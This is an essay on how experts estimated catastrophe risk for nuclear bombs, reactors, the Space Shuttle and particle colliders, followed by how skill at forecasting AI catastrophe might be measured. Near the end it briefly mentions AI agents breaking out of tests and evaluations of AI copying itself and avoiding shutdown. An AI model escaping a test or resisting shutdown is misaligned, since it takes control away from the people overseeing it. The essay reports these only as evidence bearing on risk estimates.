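People have had to estimate the chance of disaster for several earlier technologies with little or no accident record, including nuclear bombs, nuclear power stations, the Space Shuttle and particle colliders. The conclusion that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere has held up for eighty years, but NASA management's estimate of the risk of losing a Shuttle was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

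### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942, while physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, explained why they did not expect this.

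The scientists compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision would cause fusion, which probably overstated the rate by at least a factor of two. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the highest temperatures they considered, the losses were less than three times the gains, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have produced those temperatures.

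The Manhattan Project's physicists did not calculate a probability of global catastrophe. The figure people usually quote comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Compton told Buck he would have cancelled the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan) gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.

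Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton never corrected Buck. In 1975 another physicist cited the interview in a warning about nuclear explosions, and Bethe answered the next year that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

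Later work supports Bethe. In 1979 two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that no explosion could set off such a reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

The Manhattan Project scientists were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, although the famous probability had no basis. The physicist Michael Wiescher points out in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* that they overlooked a smaller effect, in which a bomb's neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into long-lived radioactive carbon.

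### Castle Bravo

Eight years after that report, weapon designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium in the hydrogen bomb they tested, would contribute almost nothing. Fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced more fuel for fusion. Ord and colleagues note that fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

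Both groups were ignorant of an important nuclear reaction, but they handled this differently. The 1946 report replaced the unknown fusion rate with the most dangerous value that could be justified. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate and in effect set lithium-7's contribution to zero. For a cautious upper limit, they could have treated all the lithium as fuel. Scaling up their forecast in proportion would have given 10 to 20 megatons, a crude range that includes the real yield.

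However, a cautious assumption only helps with a process someone has thought of. Nobody at Los Alamos could have chosen a pessimistic value for a reaction that was missing from the calculation.

### Core melts

In the 1950s, McCullough, Mills and Teller observed in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, which left too few to estimate a rate from. Twenty years later, a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen tried to calculate the risk of an accident from the chances that a reactor's parts would fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400.

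Reactors had no record of disasters, but pumps, valves and electrical switches had failure records. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to combine those records with estimates of human error. After studying two American reactors in detail, they estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They expected most melts to kill few people or none. According to the study's summary, an accident killing a thousand people would happen among 100 nuclear plants about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite strike that deadly.

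Failures with a common cause were especially hard to estimate. Suppose each of two safety valves fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a million, but if whatever disables one always disables the other, both fail one time in a thousand. For many such cases, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two limits, which here is about 1 in 32,000, although the physics of valves gives no reason to prefer that number.

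In 1978 a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group approved of the study's event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged their error bands "greatly understated". It criticized the data, the statistics and the treatment of failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

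Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. WASH-1400 had shown that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, and Lewis's group had complained that regulators were giving this finding too little attention.

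Reactors melted down at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Whether this record refutes the estimate of 1 in 20,000 depends on what we count. The table gives the chance of at least as many core melts as happened, if the estimate were right and the melts were independent. It uses round figures for operating experience to date.

| What we count | Reactor-years | Expected | Happened | Chance of at least that many |
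|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts in the United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Major accidents worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

Defenders of the study can use the first row, because Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of American reactors and didn't examine the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. Critics can use the last row, because three reactors melted at Fukushima. They can also add accidents in which a small part of the fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Under the study's estimate, the resulting total of six accidents worldwide would have a chance of about 0.06%, although the added accidents were milder than the meltdowns the study covered.

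The last row also counts the three Fukushima reactors as independent failures, although a single tsunami flooded the backup power for all of them. For judging the estimate, they are closer to one failure than three. But people living nearby still faced three damaged reactors, and anyone who assumed the reactors would fail independently would have considered that combination almost impossible.

WASH-1400 included the loss of all electrical power as a possible cause of a core melt, and in 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required American plants to prepare for it. But WASH-1400 also concluded that floods and earthquakes would add little to the total risk, and so underestimated the chance that they would cut off a plant's power.

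### The Space Shuttle

The evidence against the Space Shuttle estimate is much clearer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) reports that NASA managers told the commission they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

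On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and lost one about every 270 years. In fact the shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost with everyone aboard. If every flight has the same independent chance p of disaster, then

P(two or more losses) = 1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135 × p × (1 − p)¹³⁴.

The chance of at least two losses is about one in a million if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is right, and about 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 is right. Someone who began 99.9% sure of the managers' figure, and gave the remaining 0.1% to the engineers', should be less than 0.4% sure of the managers' figure after the two losses.

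Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The managers' figure is far outside that range. The estimate of 1 in 100 is inside it, but the losses don't show that it was exactly right, because the range is wide and the risk changed when NASA redesigned the part that destroyed *Challenger*.

As Price points out, the engineers had no large trials of the shuttle to draw on, and Feynman found that they relied partly on judgment. Although the shuttle was the first vehicle of its kind, earlier rockets were a useful reference class because they also burned huge amounts of fuel very quickly and could fail in many of the same ways. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman described a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, which found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. The officer then allowed for the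 greater care NASA took with the shuttle and estimated a failure rate close to 1 in 100.

The immediate cause of the *Challenger* disaster was the failure of the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets that stiffened in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Price writes that Thiokol's managers first agreed with the engineers, then overruled them after objections from NASA officials, one of whom asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

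The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 had a different cause. A piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged the wing, which failed during re-entry. So an engineer who had known only about the O-rings could have estimated the overall risk correctly without foreseeing one of the two losses. The record of rockets in general is a useful starting point partly because it includes failures nobody predicted.

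### Particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate.

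In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) concluded that theory and evidence firmly excluded a disaster and saw no reason to delay the collider. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, small enough for a collision to produce it, and negatively charged, and they thought each of these unlikely. They also cited the Moon's survival through about 5 billion years of cosmic rays, which sometimes cause collisions there like those in RHIC.

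Busza and colleagues made calculations based on the Moon's survival under several assumptions. In one case, they found that if RHIC were certain to produce a dangerous strangelet within ten years, cosmic rays should already have produced about 10,000 on the Moon. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that it only limits the risk to about 1 in 10,000, which is too high to call comfortable when the Earth is at stake.

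The Moon's survival rules out a high risk from RHIC much more firmly than a low one, so the margin is less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk were close to 100%, we would expect 10,000 strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be effectively zero. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, we would expect only one. The chance of none would then be e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the Moon's survival would not be surprising. The lowest risk we could rule out with 95% confidence is about 3 in 10,000, because we would then expect three strangelets and the chance of none would be about 5%.

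After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000, removed the reassuring phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Many accounts say the limit changed from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. Those figures come from Kent's paper, in which he accidentally doubled the probabilities. He corrected them in 2015 after Eric Johnson, a law professor, asked about them.

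Another group used the rate at which stars explode to derive a tighter limit of 1 in 50 million for RHIC's ten-year run. They said this showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but that is 50 million ten-year runs, so at their limit we would expect about one catastrophe. Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd".

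Kent said that these numbers are upper limits rather than estimates. The true risk may well be zero. Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory, and in their revised paper they admitted that observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit under worst-case assumptions. For example, a strangelet that lasted only a fraction of a second might have time to start growing inside the Earth but would decay in space before it reached a star. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent explains that such loopholes are easy to neglect because physicists usually ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but a 1% chance of error is alarming when the aim is to rule out the destruction of the Earth.

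RHIC ran for more than two decades without harm, but that is little evidence for or against any of these numbers. If the risk over ten years had been 1 in 10,000, RHIC would still have had a 99.99% chance of running safely for those ten years. Someone who had thought that risk and zero risk equally likely would then have been 50.0025% confident that the risk was zero. A clean record is informative only if it is long enough that a higher risk would probably have caused an accident. Even if all 135 shuttle flights had been safe, they could not have shown that the risk per flight was as low as 1 in 100,000.

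A selection effect also applies here, as with past inventions, because everyone who checks will find that their planet has survived. Ord and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in the safety argument in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom filled it using estimates of when planets like the Earth formed. If disasters were common, surviving observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year, provided their model of planet formation is right.

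The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised similar fears about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) shows how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black hole would evaporate at once, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether it would. CERN then commissioned a longer analysis, published in 2008, which rested partly on the survival of white dwarf stars.

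Johnson thinks this history could be a sign that the physicists were seeking support for a conclusion they had already reached. John Ellis, who worked on one of the reviews, called the reviews' outcome "a foregone conclusion". Ellis also said that each new worry failed for the same reason, that the experiment had already happened naturally, with cosmic rays. And scientists should replace a weak argument with a stronger one. Ord and colleagues criticize the overall safety case but praise the 2008 analysis because its later arguments still apply if the earlier ones fail.

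### The errors that recur

The most damaging errors were omissions. Arithmetic mistakes mattered less, and Kent's factor of two made no difference to his argument. The Bravo designers left out a reaction, and the planners of Fukushima's defences did not allow for a large enough wave. Some of the missing causes could be foreseen, as Boisjoly showed by describing one in a memo.

Backups also failed together. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, and the cold stiffened both. If each seal had failed one time in 300 (an invented rate) and the failures had been independent, both would have failed together about one time in 90,000, close to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. A calculation made in good faith can therefore produce a figure that low by assuming independence, even when the real risk is far higher.

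Institutional pressure favored carrying on. NASA had a launch schedule. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, its rival. All four physicists on the Brookhaven committee had research funding from the US Department of Energy, which also funded the laboratory. Johnson adds that independent experts may not exist in such a specialized field, since half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. The physicists may have been right in every case, but such ties are a reason to ask outsiders to look for flaws.

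The most useful estimates helped people find something to check or fix, which Compton's three in a million did not. WASH-1400 gave an unreliable total, but its ranking of accidents was valuable, and regulators could have acted on that ranking before Three Mile Island. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would have been useful even if the true risk had been 1 in 30 or 1 in 300, because any of these was a reason to take the O-rings seriously.

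We can't infer how often estimates fail from a handful of cases, partly because people remember these cases for being dramatic. Castle Bravo is famous because the forecast was so wrong, while few people have heard of the many nuclear tests that went roughly as planned. This makes experts look worse than they are. Another selection effect makes them look better, because if experts had underestimated a risk of extinction and the extinction had happened, no one would be left to record the error. Averaging the known errors and using the result to correct estimates for AI would therefore be a mistake.

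### What AI has in common with them

Estimating the risk from AI is more like estimating the risk of a reactor or shuttle accident than the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Physicists could check whether nitrogen in the air would burn by comparing two rates and showing that one was always larger. Nobody has found a similar comparison for AI that would settle the question without a probability.

Common-cause failures may be a greater problem for AI than they were for reactors, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. A second model trained on similar data may not be an independent safeguard. Commercial pressure on AI companies is at least as strong as the schedule pressure was on NASA, and many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them.

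Price points out two differences that make AI harder to judge. Boisjoly and his colleagues had helped design the system they warned about, so it was clear who the experts were. With AI, leading scientists disagree about whether there is a serious danger. NASA also had a procedure for hearing engineers' objections, though it failed, whereas Price thought in 2023 that no institution was responsible for hearing such objections about AI.

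AI developers have something like the shuttle's early warnings. On flights before *Challenger*, hot gas had burned partway through some O-rings. Because the worst burn went only a third of the way through a ring, NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood them. When an AI agent breaks out of a test and does little harm, the incident can likewise be read as evidence of a safety margin or as evidence that nobody understands the system.

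## Can skill at forecasting AI catastrophe be measured?

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to show that the engineers' estimate of its risk was much better than the managers'. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't be judged by waiting for a similar record, so people who want to know whose P(doom) to trust look at how well forecasters have done on other questions, or at how well they predict one another's forecasts.

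### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Suppose it rains on two days out of ten. Ana gives a 20% chance of rain every day. Ben gives 50% on four days, including the two wet ones, and 0% on the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because they help tell wet days from dry ones.

A scoring rule rewards both qualities. If f is the forecast, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

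Brier score = average of (f − x)²

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened).

Ana's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.10, while their logarithmic scores are 0.50 and 0.28. Lower is better under both rules. Both are also "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

The two rules treat confident mistakes very differently. If it had also rained on one of the days when Ben said 0%, his Brier score would have risen to 0.20, but his logarithmic score would have become infinite. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, both rules give nearly the same score to forecasters whose low probabilities were far apart. A forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and a forecast of one in a million gets practically zero.

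### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other threats. They worked in teams, refined their forecasts in four stages, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. "Extinction" here includes the population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

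| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

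Four months of argument hardly changed the participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because they faced no prospect of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast about 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

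There are also more mundane explanations. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A follow-up in 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fall partly reflected outside events, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates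 attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, so much of the dispute was again about which reference class to use. The gap between their forecasts shrank when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, including a large fall in population or well-being, to which the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%.

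### Three years later

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

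Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and their overall accuracy was nearly identical. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

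The institute wanted to know whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The 38 questions barely distinguished good forecasters from poor ones, so they can't show what the good ones believe. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is also limited evidence, because none of the benchmarks tested what the two sides disagreed about. In the 2023 follow-up, both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

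### Forecasters who never go below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a very long record could not expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

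Those numbers depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's score then depends mostly on luck, and a tiny difference in skill disappears in the noise. (For that case the numbers aren't exaggerated. Keeping the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out gives about two billion and two trillion.)

If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, because they give identical answers to 99% of them. What matters is the difference between their scores on each question. If its mean is m and its variance is v, F has about a 95% chance of winning after

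N ≈ 2.7 × v / m²

questions, where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below 95% of the time. Let e be G's minimum, 0.01, and p the true probability. For the logarithmic score,

m = ∫ [p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))] dp ≈ e²/4

v ≈ ∫ p [ln(p/e)]² dp = e²/4

N ≈ 2.7 × 4/e² ≈ 108,000.

For the Brier score,

m = ∫ (e − p)² dp = e³/3

v ≈ ∫ 4p(e − p)² dp = e⁴/3

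N ≈ 2.7 × 3/e² ≈ 81,000.

All the integrals run from 0 to e because F and G agree everywhere else. So the answer is roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure and ten million times fewer than their higher one.

Even most of those questions are unnecessary. Only about 1,000 of them have true probabilities below 1%, and a tournament could consist entirely of such questions. A thousand is about enough because roughly ten of the events would happen if each had a 1% chance, but only about five actually would. The formula is rough with so few events, but the order of magnitude is right.

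A tournament of this size could expose a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Ruling out 1% requires about 300 similar events in a row not to happen, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. The dispute between 3% and 0.38% is at the easier end of this range, so rarity alone doesn't make skill at such estimates impossible to measure.

### Does the skill carry over?

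Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, which the correction doesn't affect. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because predicting elections has too little to do with predicting aliens. A thousand questions about rare events would probably concern things like floods, engine failures and outsiders winning elections. A forecaster could do well on many of them by looking up past frequencies, which she can't do for AI catastrophe.

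There is some evidence on when forecasting skill lasts. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The score can be read as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case that happened than to a random one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over twenty-five, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

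So some people can forecast some subjects decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that specialists do well where the causes are fairly regular. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. AI catastrophe could resemble either. It also matters a great deal for P(doom) that the measure tests only the order of the forecasts. Someone who divided all their probabilities by ten would get the same score.

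### Predicting the other forecasters

If nobody will learn the answer in time, organizers can reward people for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to try to do the same.

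This can go wrong if forecasters match one another without doing the work. Three people asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century could all write "0", match perfectly and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy is not stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work regardless, and if they expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

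They tested the method on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed to match the real outcomes, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't count. Median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group, so predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcomes. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the panel group did slightly worse than the outcome group but still better than the control group.

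The superforecasters in that experiment were competing to match real outcomes, such as the price of oil, that anyone could look up. When they forecast AI extinction, they are trying to match other people's opinions, which nothing has yet corrected. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the average forecast she expects from the others. If she believes 0.1%, expects them to say 3%, and gives the two equal weight, she reports 1.55%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's errors are independent and average out to zero, which is hard to believe of people who have read the same arguments about AI.

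The 2022 tournament used a version of the method for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what experts and superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, the best predictors were less worried. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. But the expert figure comes from five people. The superforecasters also did better only at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot.

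The method will be harder to use again. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians now give everyone an obvious number to aim for, so later estimates could converge without anyone learning anything. Questions that ask people to predict one another's views can also confuse those who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on a newer expert panel because of an error involving one of these questions.

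### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, can help show what forecasters disagree about. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully replace human labour exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% without that condition, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The comparison is rough because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement was not about whether such AI would exist by 2070.

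Conditional forecasts can also show which future events ought to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030 at 20%. If the discovery would lower her estimate to 6.2%, its absence has to raise it to 29.7%, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

In 2030 people will be able to check whether the discovery happened, but not whether 6.2% was the right response to it.

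In the 2023 follow-up, the two sides spent weeks looking for questions like this. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. But sceptics said real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would. The incidents of 2026 come close to what they asked to see, so they would be worth asking again.

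Politicians would most like to know how much a law would reduce the risk, but conditional forecasts can mislead them about this. Karger and colleagues give the example of face masks. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a law would halve the risk in either case, from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.5%. Governments pass the law in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones. Then

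P(catastrophe given the law) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 8.1%

P(catastrophe given no law) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%.

A reader who compared the two figures would conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Two teams of experienced forecasters used that wording to rank policies against Covid, and Karger and colleagues think the ranking holds up in hindsight. They could compare it with later research on Covid, but there won't be any such research for a policy against extinction.

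### Milestones

The advantage of forecasting nearer events is that people find out whether the forecasts were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with organizers tracking the accuracy of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It cites Jacob Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as the MATH test. The paper also says that nobody has worked out how to extend such methods to distant questions.

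More recent forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of its panel in April and May. Panelists predicted how long a software task, as measured by METR, the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

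The panel has raised its forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AI can beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, whose benchmark forecasts had been much further off, now expect it slightly sooner than the experts do.

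Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones, because a good record on some of them is evidence of skill on others. But they worry that the forecasts people can score are often not about the milestones that matter. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought success on exams couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers.

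### Who makes the forecasts

People who estimate P(doom) are not a random sample, and averaging their estimates would not remove a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the selection favours high estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which gives them reason to think it might do so for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common.

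*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong self-selection can be. It reports on a survey of 89 people who attended a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development goes on unimpeded, was already 50% before the discussion and rose to 70% afterwards. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, a larger shift than four months of argument had produced among the tournament's participants. Among the self-described experts, a fifth lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

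Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. Their conclusion that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range goes too far, because under a proper scoring rule, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%.

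Superforecasters may also underestimate the risk. They earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within a year or two, where predicting little change is often right, and the same habit could explain why AI surprised them so badly. They can also suffer from groupthink. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some forecasters with outstanding recent records, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and the difference might reflect the circles they belong to.

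*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least worried. They may underestimate a danger they haven't studied, or people may study it because they are already worried, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

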